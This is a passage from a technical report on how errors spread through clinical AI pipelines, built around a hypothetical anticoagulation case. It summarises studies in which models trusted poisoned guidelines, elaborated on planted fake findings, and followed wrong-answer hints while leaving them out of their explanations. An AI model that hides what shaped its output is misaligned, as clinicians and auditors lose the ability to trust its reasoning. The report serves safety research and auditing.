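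Every component after the laboratory worked correctly. The screen shows a result from today, an accurate calculation and a real guideline passage that fits the numbers. All three depend on the same blood sample, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Some input checks would miss this error, because 0.9 is a plausible value and has today's date. A delta check, which compares a new result with the patient's earlier ones, could catch it, since her eGFR appears to have risen from 28 to 67 in four months, which is rare in chronic kidney disease. Delta checks also flag real changes, such as recovery from a sudden kidney injury, and they cannot help with a patient who has no earlier results. A second blood sample would provide independent evidence, but a second language model reading the same record would not.

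Agreement between two components is less reliable when an error in a shared input can mislead both. Suppose two components answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. They agree in 90.5% of cases, and about 1 in 360 of those shared answers is wrong. Now suppose that 4% of patients have a wrong record entry that misleads both components, that their other errors are independent, and that each is still wrong 5% of the time overall. They now agree in 98% of cases, which a hospital could mistake for an improvement, but about 1 in 24 of those shared answers is wrong.

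### Misread images and abstention

A late-fusion system combines the score from a misread image in the same way as any other score. If the image model misses Mrs. Lind's clot and returns 0.10 instead of 0.80, her combined score falls from 0.68 to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.19. This is below the hospital's threshold of 0.50, so her scan stays in its normal place in the radiologist's queue.

If the software misses a clot and gives a low score, a radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the score may still find the clot. Seeing the score first could influence the reading, so a hospital that wants an independent check should show it afterwards. This takes extra time, and the reading is still not fully independent if the radiologist and the software receive the same misleading referral note.

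If the software also drafts a report, a misread image can lead to a wrong statement with real citations. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that finds similar past chest X-rays and drafts a conclusion from their reports. When the system searched by image alone, at least one of the five closest cases shared a finding with the new one in 63% of searches. Adding the text of the new patient's report raised this to over 95%. The lower figure is the relevant one, because that report does not exist yet when the system has to draft one, and the deployed version searches by image alone.

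Samanta's system can also decline to answer when even the closest past case falls below a similarity threshold. It correctly refused a photograph that was not of a chest, but it refused none of the X-rays in its own test set, whose closest matches had an average similarity of 0.98. The threshold can reject an unsuitable picture, but this test gives no evidence that it can reject a misleading match. No radiologist formally reviewed the drafts.

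Even when abstention works, it leaves some patients without a suggestion. Suppose one of the three 95%-accurate stages declines to answer in a tenth of cases, and these contain half of its errors. Its error rate on the remaining cases falls from 5% to 2.8%, and the whole chain's accuracy on them rises from 85.7% to 87.7%, but one patient in ten gets no suggestion. The gain also depends on the system being less certain when it is wrong, and nothing about the mislabelled creatinine would have made it uncertain.

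### Retrieved passages that do not apply

Guideline retrieval can introduce an error even if the patient's data are correct. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked each stage of retrieval on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The search returned 16 passages per question. Only 22% of the passages supported anything a correct answer had to contain, and together the 16 passages covered a third of the necessary statements.

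The language models then selected poorly from the passages they received. Only 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it used about half of the relevant ones available. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B used 28% of them. With retrieval, both models' answers were less complete and up to 6% less accurate than without it. Llama's answers were over 8% less accurate when they cited irrelevant passages than when they cited relevant ones, although harder questions may partly explain that gap.

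Kim and colleagues tested two remedies: filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before the search. Together, these raised Llama's scores on two difficult sets of exam questions by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. Both models are now old, and the library included Wikipedia and textbooks as well as guidelines, so a hospital with newer models and a curated library might do better.

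A filter cannot do much if the passage looks relevant but its content is wrong. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 language models 500 invented cases. Each came with an authentic guideline and an altered copy, and the model had to choose the more trustworthy one:

| Alteration | Models chose the authentic guideline (%) |
|---|---|
| Label changed to an archived version | 93 |
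| Recommendation reversed | 60 |
| Contraindication removed | 54 |
| Advice extended to the wrong patients | 54 |
| Dose changed | 52 |
| Drug warning removed | 42 |

The 42% in the last row is below the 50% that guessing would give, but the models probably did not prefer guidelines without warnings. Eleven of them scored exactly 40% on those cases, which could happen if they noticed no difference and chose whichever guideline came first. GPT-4o-mini chose the first guideline in 96% of all cases.

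One of the removed contraindications was a minimum creatinine clearance, the kind of line that protects Mrs. Lind from dabigatran. A provenance label, which records the source, version and date of a piece of information, would not reveal that the line was missing. The models used such labels well when an old version was clearly marked, so the labels are worth having. But the hospital also needs to compare its stored copy with the publisher's text. In practice, a model may have only one copy and be unable to make that comparison.

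### False details planted in prompts

Several experiments have measured how often language models build on a false detail in a patient's case. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or imaging sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives the examples of a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". After physicians checked the cases, six models produced 5,400 answers under three conditions: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce such errors, and temperature zero, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible.

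Without the special prompt, the models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Temperature zero brought no significant improvement. The prompt helped, and it helped even more when the same group tested GPT-5, as Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, report:

| Model | Built on the false detail, no warning (%) | Built on it, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
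| Average of six models | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 7.67 |

The newer model was no safer by default, but it responded much better to a warning. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may differ in both respects.

These rates may not apply to ordinary record errors. "Serum neurostatin" does not exist, so a cautious model could in principle recognize the term as false. But a creatinine of 0.9 is normal, and a warning in the prompt would not help the model detect that the value belongs to someone else. A warning could also make a model doubt genuine but rare findings. The experiment cannot measure this effect because every case contained a fabrication.

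In a larger and more realistic study by the same group, doctors inserted false statements into real discharge letters, and the researchers sent over 3.4 million queries to 20 models, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*. False statements were especially likely to mislead the models when written in professional clinical language. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* adds that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

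A single rate also gives every fabrication the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They graded the answers by severity, since an invented treatment protocol could do more harm than an invented citation. Similarly, repeating Mrs. Lind's false creatinine in a summary matters less than using it to choose her drug.

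### Summaries and suggestions that return to the record

HIT Consultant (2026) concludes from the discharge-letter study that a program summarizing patient records may amplify an error instead of catching it. Summarizing can also introduce new errors. Suppose Mrs. Lind's notes read "no bleeding on head CT" but the summary reads "bleeding on head CT". The next component could treat this as a reason to withhold her anticoagulant. A test that scores summaries by how many words they share with the notes would barely penalize this mistake, because only one word is missing.

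A safer design links each statement in the summary to the sentence it came from and separately checks whether negated findings are still negated. The link helps only if the clinician opens it. A second model may misread the same unclear abbreviation, so its agreement with the first offers limited reassurance.

An error becomes harder to remove once a clinician accepts it. Suppose Mrs. Lind's discharge letter says that she has "near-normal kidney function" and takes dabigatran. The laboratory later discovers that the blood sample was mislabelled and corrects the creatinine, but nobody corrects the letter. At her next admission, the software finds the statement in a letter signed by a doctor, and another model may give it more weight than the original number.

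A provenance label can reduce the risk that an error spreads. If software uses a creatinine result to draft a sentence in a letter, the label would state that software drafted the sentence, which result it used and who accepted it. If the laboratory corrects the result, the system can then find the letter and flag it for review. But labels often disappear when someone copies text into a new note or sends it to another hospital. A doctor's acceptance also doesn't prove that the doctor checked the sentence, so the label should record acceptance and verification separately.

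### Missing and contradictory inputs

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the absence of a result carries information. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with breathlessness. Doctors order a chest CT for the 300 they are most worried about, and 60 of these have an embolism. Of the 700 who are not scanned, 7 have an embolism. A patient without a scan has a 1% chance of an embolism, compared with 6.7% for the whole group, because a doctor has already judged the risk to be low.

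A model can learn that patients without a CT are usually at low risk, and its predictions will be accurate as long as doctors keep ordering scans in the same way. If the scanner breaks down, the patients doctors are worried about will have no CT either. The model may then estimate their risk at about 1% when it is really 20%. Replacing the missing CT data with an average value avoids this mistake but discards the information in the doctor's decision about whether to order a scan.

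It is better to give the model the reason a result is missing: nobody ordered the test, the result is still pending, or the test failed. Hospitals do not always record the reason, and their ordering habits differ, so developers need to retest this approach at each site. The system should also abstain if a result it needs is still pending.

Baydili and colleagues list robustness to missing data as a requirement for multimodal systems, but it is hard to test properly. The image-removal tests described earlier delete scans from patients who had them, and those patients differ in other ways from patients without scans. A more realistic test would use patients whose scans were actually missing and follow them long enough to learn their diagnosis.

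Another problem is that combining scores can hide contradictions between inputs. With equal weights, a record score of 0.90 and an image score of 0.10 produce a combined score of 0.50, as do two scores of 0.50. The first pair might mean that the system has attached the wrong patient's scan. Language models may ignore one of the conflicting inputs, as some systems did with many of the swapped X-rays in Lotfinia and colleagues' test.

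When two components disagree strongly, the system could instead abstain and ask a clinician to look at both inputs. This would catch some mix-ups, though it would also flag useful disagreements, such as an unexpected clot in a patient with mild symptoms. It would not catch Mrs. Lind's wrong creatinine, because all the components that used it agreed.

### Models that change their own data

When clinicians follow a model's advice, they change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to evaluate or retrain the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make a harmful model look successful.

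Their example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital limits the therapy to patients whom a model expects to survive for six months. The model uses the tumour's growth rate. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds the therapy from the patients who would benefit most.

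Suppose there are 100 patients in each group (the numbers are for illustration). Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group, but it doubles survival in the other:

| | Before: all patients treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
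| Survivors whom the model expected to survive (sensitivity) | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 60 of 80 (0.75) |
| Deaths that the model expected (specificity) | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 80 of 120 (0.67) |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model with only two possible predictions, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It rises even though 20 more patients have died because the hospital withheld a treatment that worked, based on the model's pessimistic predictions.

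A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose a model flags 100 of 200 patients as high-risk. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would die. Doctors treat the flagged patients and only 20 of them die, which lowers the model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitors only AUROC might keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, does not solve the problem. In both examples the model predicts a rate of 40% in the affected group, and the observed rate after deployment is 20%. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment did not change or the change did not affect outcomes, so in that sense the model was useless for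 treatment decisions.

The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Simulations of the same setting also produced harmful models with a rising AUROC when treatment effects were ordinary in size. These results don't show how often this happens in practice.

Retraining can turn a helpful model into a harmful one. In the second example, the new data show a death rate of only 20% in the high-risk group. A model retrained on these data will predict 20%, and if the alert threshold is 30%, it will stop flagging these patients. Doctors may then stop treating them, and the death rate could return to 40%.

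Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate three situations: retraining a model after use, building a new model while another was in use, and running two models at once (OR Manager, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, 2023). The models predicted acute kidney injury and death. Using them could impair both their own performance and that of other models (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). In a multimodal system with several predictive parts, retraining one part separately may therefore not be safe if another has already changed how doctors treat the same patients. The size of the simulated effect depends on how the researchers assumed clinicians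 would respond.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of the patients whom predictions have affected. Safe retraining requires this tracking, but it is not enough, because a log may record that a doctor saw a score but not whether the score changed the treatment. If developers drop all affected patients from the new training data, they lose most of the high-risk cases. If they keep those patients, they still do not know what would have happened without treatment.

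van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians. The comparison group would also provide training data that the model had not directly influenced. A hospital that already believes the model saves lives may be reluctant to keep such a group, even though without one it has no reliable way to check that belief.

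## What an audit record must contain and how it is tested

Suppose Mrs. Lind bleeds while taking dabigatran. An investigator opens her chart and finds a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, because the laboratory has since corrected the result from the mislabelled sample. The software should have ruled out dabigatran at that value. The investigator can explain why it did not only if the audit record includes a copy of the 0.9 mg/dL that the software received.

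### What to store

An audit record should contain copies of the inputs, because a link to the chart leads to whatever the chart contains today. The investigator also needs the other items below to reconstruct the decision:

| Item | What to store | Example from Mrs. Lind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Each value as the model received it, with its unit, source and date; any result still pending | Creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, later corrected to 1.9 |
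| Images and reports | The exact scan, the version of the report, and whether the model received pixels or text | A preliminary CT report that the radiologist later revised |
| Software | Versions of every model, prompt and rule, with thresholds and settings | Fusion weights of 0.3 and 0.7, alert threshold of 0.50 |
| Guideline | Edition and retrieved passages, including those the filter rejected | The passage on mild to moderate kidney disease |
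| Output | Full text, component scores and confidence | Record score 0.40, image score 0.80, combined score 0.68 |
| Display | What appeared on the screen, when and to whom | An eGFR whose date was visible only after a click |
| Response | Acceptance, change or rejection, with the time and any reason | The doctor accepts the suggestion after four seconds |
| Final action | The order, later changes to it and the drug the patient received | Dabigatran for two days, then another drug |

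An audit record needs separate entries for what the model produced and what the screen displayed. If the model wrote a warning about kidney function and the screen cut it off after two lines, the record should not show that the doctor ignored the warning. The doctor's response to an alert and the final action also need separate entries because they can differ, as with the emergency physicians in Seoul who withdrew an order after an alert and later placed it again.

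A replay also requires a working copy of the software. If an outside company hosts the language model and retires the version that was used, the investigator can read the record but cannot rerun the case. Even the same version may give different answers to identical inputs, so the investigator should run the unaltered case several times before changing anything. If the suggestion changes in 2 of 10 unaltered runs, a single change after correcting the creatinine value is weak evidence that the wrong value caused the original suggestion.

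### One case and the whole system

The record of one case can help show what determined a particular suggestion. To learn how often suggestions are wrong, and for which patients, auditors need the records of many patients and their eventual diagnoses.

Audit records must include patients for whom no alert appeared. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a suspected embolism, the model flagged 260 and missed 20 clots among the other 740. Auditors who check only the alerts will find the 80 false alarms but none of the 20 missed clots. Auditors should also check a random sample of patients without alerts.

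Drift is a change in a system's performance over time. It may follow a software update, a new laboratory method or a change in the hospital's patients. To separate these causes, a hospital can keep a fixed set of stored cases and run the system on it after every update. If accuracy falls on the fixed set, the software is the cause. If accuracy holds on the fixed set but falls among recent patients, the cause is probably the patients, their data or the way doctors work. A fall among recent patients can even be a good sign, as with the helpful model described earlier.

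Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with an embolism speak the local language, and the other 100 need an interpreter and have shorter notes. If the system detects 828 clots in the larger group (92%) and 72 in the smaller one (72%), its overall sensitivity is 90%. A small hospital might see only 20 patients from the smaller group in a year. If the system detects 14 of their clots, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the hospital would have to pool its data with other hospitals or wait several years for a more precise estimate.

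A software change can affect groups differently without changing the total. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, ran their diagnostic agent, Decision2Care, with three interchangeable models on the same 546 emergency admissions:

| Diagnosis | Admissions | Accuracy with Jev (%) | With PPLX decider (%) | With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
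| All 12 diseases | 546 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 129 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 87.8 |
| Urinary tract infection | 18 | 82.2 | 61.1 | 52.2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| Heart attack | 13 | 69.2 | 90.8 | 84.6 |

A hospital that replaced Jev with Qwen and monitored only overall accuracy would see almost no change, even though accuracy for urinary infections had fallen by 30 percentage points. The disease groups are small, so the differences for individual diseases are uncertain. Bao and colleagues report diagnostic accuracy by disease but not by age, sex or ethnicity, so a hospital would need to check accuracy by those characteristics itself.

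### Why a written explanation may not reveal the cause

If an investigator asks the language model why it suggested dabigatran, the model generates its answer in the same way that it generated the suggestion, and nothing ensures that the answer describes what determined the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the causal factors behind an output, and notes earlier evidence that features of a prompt can influence models that never mention them.

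Some researchers instead call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the text the model received. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports that 91–96% of ChatGPT's explanations met this definition. Such an explanation can still leave out the real cause of the model's output. "Her creatinine is 0.9, so dabigatran is an option" agrees with Mrs. Lind's erroneous record, but the model might have listed dabigatran whatever her creatinine was.

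A citation has the same weakness, because the cited passage may support the suggestion even if the model would have written the same words without it. To check, the investigator can remove the passage and repeat the run, or change the passage's kidney limit from 30 to 20 and see whether dabigatran returns to the list. If neither change affects the output, the citation may still help a doctor verify the advice, but there is no evidence that the passage shaped it.

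### Tests of explanations on medical questions

In 2026, two groups each tested explanations this way on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 questions to six models and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Removing a symptom changed it least often (19.2%), and removing an anatomical finding changed it most often (31.8%).

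The other 77% of the concepts may still have been relevant. Suppose Mrs. Lind's record contains both an eGFR of 27 and the phrase "severe chronic kidney disease". Either is enough to rule out dabigatran, so a test that removes one item at a time would class both as unnecessary, although removing them together would change the answer.

Chance can distort the result in the other direction. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the models did not always give the same answer. The score nevertheless counts every change after a removal as an effect of that removal. In their worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, removing any of three concepts changed the answer, and two of these were DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function. The printed case lists neither among the baby's findings, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

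Chance may also partly explain why removals changed the answer more often when the model's original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), and more often on questions where the model's answers varied between runs. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But an unstable answer is also more likely to change without any removal, and an easy question often contains several clues that are each enough to answer it. Comparing these results with repeated runs of the unaltered questions would help separate these explanations.

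Agreement between models is weak evidence that they share the same reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Differences in wording may explain some of the low overlap, since the concepts a single model cited in different runs overlapped by only 3–14%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. When the researchers blanked out one quotation, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. They treat this figure as a lower bound, because the method cannot detect steps that matter only in combination.

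Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence, because the researchers added a known influence. They ended each prompt with a hint that named a wrong option as correct:

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer (%) | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74 | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80 | 69 | In about half of cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | Almost never |

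The hint clearly changed most of the answers, but the explanations from two of the models left it out. Hospital records contain similar hints, such as a referral note that reads "probable embolism". An explanation that lists only breathlessness and a fast pulse could hide that phrase's influence. But hospital notes rarely state the answer as bluntly as these hints did, and newer models may behave differently.

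Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes to match. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which applies this method to medical models that process images, warns that a model may follow whatever text it receives. In that case, a changed answer does not show that the model's own reasoning produced its original answer.

Bolla and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis. An investigator following this advice would test the stated reason in a replay before reporting it as the cause.

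### A model with ten separate routes

Another approach is to build the model so its internal weights are easier to inspect. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a fusion model for intensive care that combines laboratory values and vital signs, clinical notes and chest X-rays.

The data pass through ten routes. Three carry one modality each. Six carry ordered pairs: in N←L, the model updates its encoding of the notes with information from the laboratory data, while L←N does the reverse. The tenth route combines all three modalities. For each patient and each condition, the model adds up the routes:

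d = Σ Rᵣ × αᵣ × eᵣ

Here, eᵣ is the content of route r, a list of 128 numbers. The activation αᵣ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the route is active for this patient. The coefficient Rᵣ measures how relevant the route is to the condition, and the ten coefficients add up to 1. The model converts the sum d into a probability. An auditor can inspect the product Rᵣ × αᵣ, called the effective weight.

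The auditor can also mask a modality after training, without retraining the model. To mask the notes, the software switches off the six routes that use them and rescales the coefficients of the other four.

Hooman and colleagues tested the model on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. It predicted death with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the best competing fusion method and 0.72 for late fusion. Across 25 conditions, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.75 and 0.71. They then masked the X-rays or the notes and measured F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a single score from 0 to 1:

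| Condition group | F1 with all data | F1 without X-rays | F1 without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Respiratory | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Metabolic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Most of this is plausible. Chest X-rays matter for lung disease, and laboratory values are enough for most metabolic conditions. But for cerebrovascular disease, mainly stroke, F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.12 without the notes, and Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model relies on keywords. They may be right, but the notes may also contain clinical findings that indicate a stroke, which a chest X-ray cannot show. An auditor would have to read the notes to tell whether the model uses such findings or repeats a diagnosis that a doctor had already written down.

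The same condition shows why a routing weight does not prove cause. The model gave 40% of its weight to the route that updates the X-ray with the notes, but masking the X-ray lowered F1 by only 0.01. The route probably carried information from the notes, so an auditor who relied on the weight could overestimate the importance of the X-ray.

How much a route adds to the sum also depends on the size of its content. A route with a weight of 0.40 and a content value of 0.1 adds 0.04, while a route with a weight of 0.10 and a content value of 2 adds 0.20. The weights describe only what happens inside the model, so a large weight on a laboratory value is not evidence that the value caused the patient's illness.

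Masking is a better test of dependence, but some of the loss in performance may come from giving the model an unfamiliar combination of inputs, because it was trained only on patients with all three modalities. For predicting death, laboratory data alone gave an AUROC of 0.76, higher than laboratory data with notes (0.74) or with X-rays (0.70), although extra information should not make a well-adapted model worse.

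### An agent that logs its choices as probabilities

Decision2Care, the agent that Bao and colleagues developed, produces no written reasoning. It answers typed questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. One type is a choice from a list, such as the next action or the most likely diagnosis. The other is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a lipase test now. A decision model, usually Jev from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for every possible answer.

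Ordinary software then applies fixed rules. In each round, it carries out the most probable action: examining the patient, checking vital signs, ordering laboratory tests or imaging, reviewing home medication, or making the final diagnosis. It orders a test if the probability of "yes" reaches 0.5, then adds the result to the patient's data and starts the next round. At the end, further choices narrow the diagnosis from a chapter of the standard disease classification to a single code.

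The log contains each question, the data available at that point, every probability, the rule and the result. In one case, a patient had abdominal pain shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the agent gave pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.05 and gallbladder inflammation 0.89, even though the gallbladder had been removed. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT and to 0.96 after a chest CT. A reviewer can see when the assessment changed, but not why the model returned 0.45 rather than 0.20.

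These disease probabilities also did not influence which tests the agent ordered. Bao and colleagues obtained them by asking separate questions about the saved data, while the agent acted on its answers to other questions. The disease probabilities are therefore useful for following a case, but the probabilities used to select each action are the direct record of what the agent did.

The log records treatment decisions in the same way. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. Its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then its replacement, cefazolin, before accepting ciprofloxacin. An investigator can trace the final order through all three attempts.

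### Accuracy compared with language-model agents

The 546 admissions came from MIMIC-IV and covered 12 diseases. Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, an agent in which a language model questions a simulated patient and requests tests. They ran each system five times per patient:

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
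|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (%) | 86.5 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| Median time per case (seconds) | 2.2 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 100.1 |
| Cost per case (US$) | 0.0024 | 0.0376 | 0.1266 | 0.1460 |

Decision2Care matched the weakest version of MIRA-v2 and was significantly less accurate than the other two. More than half of that gap came from cases of gallbladder inflammation, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Its main advantage is speed, which makes repeated replays practical.

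Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation account for 277 of the 546 admissions, so the total depends heavily on these two conditions. Decision2Care was right in 99.9% of appendicitis cases but in only 45.7% of pneumonia cases and 42.9% of bleeds around the brain, although only 21 patients had pneumonia and 7 had such bleeds.

The systems also received the history differently. Decision2Care read the recorded history, which for 164 patients included information from their stay in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient whose instructions limited what it could reveal about that stay. This probably favoured Decision2Care, so its real disadvantage in accuracy may be larger than the table shows.

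### Removing results and repeating the diagnosis

Bao and colleagues removed one source at a time from each patient's final chart and repeated the diagnosis to see which results it depended on. Removing the CT report lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the 303 patients who had one, and removing the ultrasound report lowered it by 16.4 points among 146 patients.

The largest effect was in pancreatitis, which doctors diagnose partly by measuring the enzymes lipase and amylase. Removing these two measurements lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points among the 37 patients who had them, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other source made no difference in pancreatitis. Across all diseases, removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 percentage points or less, though other results may have contained the same information.

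These replays repeated only the final diagnosis, so the agent could not order another test in place of the missing one. They show what the diagnosis depended on once the chart was complete, but not what the agent would have done if the laboratory had been unable to measure lipase.

Repeated runs sometimes gave different answers on the same inputs. In 95 of the 546 admissions, the five runs did not all produce the same diagnosis. When the researchers asked the treatment questions again with unchanged data, 73 of 3,875 decisions to treat switched to "no". This variation is far too small to explain a drop of 54 points, but it could explain a changed answer in a single patient.

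### Four confident errors

After each diagnosis, the agent estimated the probability that the diagnosis was correct. In the main run, the estimate was at least 0.70 for 269 of the 546 patients, and 265 of those diagnoses were right. The other 277 cases would go to a clinician for review. They included 67 of the 71 errors, but about three in four of them (210) were correct diagnoses.

Bao and colleagues examined the four errors above the threshold. In each, confidence had jumped from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a particular imaging report arrived:

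| Recorded diagnosis | Agent's diagnosis | What the replay showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Gallbladder inflammation | Adding the lipase result left the diagnosis unchanged but lowered confidence to 0.62 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | Gallstones without inflammation | Correct without the report |
| Gallbladder inflammation | Blocked bile duct | Correct without the report |
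| Gallbladder inflammation | Blood in the abdomen | Correct without the report |

In the pancreatitis case, the agent never ordered the enzyme tests, and the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (gallbladder inflammation). The agent adopted the radiologist's wording as its diagnosis. With the lipase result, the case would have fallen below the threshold and gone to a clinician.

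The case of the patient with blood in the abdomen is less clearly an error. The CT was taken the day after gallbladder surgery and did show a collection of blood. The agent coded this complication, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation. A reviewer with the log can see that the mismatch is about which diagnosis to code, but an accuracy score would count it as a failure.

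The replays are strong evidence that the reports caused three of the errors. However, removing CT reports from all patients made many correct diagnoses wrong, so the replays do not show that the agent should rely less on imaging reports. Decision2Care reads only the text of these reports, so its log cannot show whether the radiologist misread the scan.

### Ranking is not calibration

The confidence score ranked correct diagnoses above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.83, about as well as a measure that requires five runs of MIRA-v2. Bao and colleagues did not test its calibration, but their averages show that a doctor should not read the score as the probability of being right:

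| Condition | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 65 | 86.5 |
| History withheld | 54 | 59.4 |
| Decisive results replaced with normal ones | 38 | 22.2 |

The agent was underconfident with complete records and overconfident with misleading results. Its confidence score fell in both altered conditions, which is useful, and only 4.2% of the cases with replaced results stayed above the threshold. But 16% of those diagnoses were wrong, compared with under 2% normally. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own patients and check it again after any change in the data.

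### Whether the log helps clinicians

All of these tests used stored records, and the agent's output affected nobody's care. In the test that came closest to human review, three intensive care clinicians studied 72 cases to assess the agent's predictions of death. They first made their own predictions, then saw which records the agent had read, its action probabilities and its prediction. In 196 of 216 reviews, they found that the agent had read every essential record. They rated its prediction as at least defensible in 182.

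The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions. For death within 90 days, the prediction was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases, which accounted for 99 of the 216 reviews. Clinicians rated a prediction as less than defensible in only 34 reviews. Even if all 34 involved wrong predictions, clinicians still found the wrong prediction defensible in 65 of the 99 reviews.

That may not reflect poor judgment, because a reasonable prediction about survival can turn out wrong, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the three clinicians had been wrong themselves. But the study had no comparison group without the log, and the clinicians made no treatment decisions. To find out whether the log improves review, researchers would have to give it to only some clinicians, then count the wrong suggestions each group rejected and the correct ones it kept.

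## Controls for questioning and overriding a suggestion

Clinicians need to be able to act on doubts about a suggestion before the order takes effect. How easily they can do this depends on the controls the hospital has chosen. Some only display information, while others block an order until a condition is met or a colleague agrees.

### From a line of text to switching the tool off

Suppose Mrs. Lind's record contains her correct creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, and her doctor orders dabigatran anyway. The table lists seven possible controls, from weakest to strongest. The delays are rough estimates because they depend on staffing and screen design.

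| Control | In Mrs. Lind's case | Who can act | What the log can contain | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Her kidney function appears beside the drug list | Anyone who looks | What was on the screen | None |
| Advisory | A message says dabigatran is unsuitable | The doctor, who can carry on without answering | The message and the order that followed | Seconds |
| Acknowledgement | The doctor must close the message to continue | The doctor | The click and its time | Seconds |
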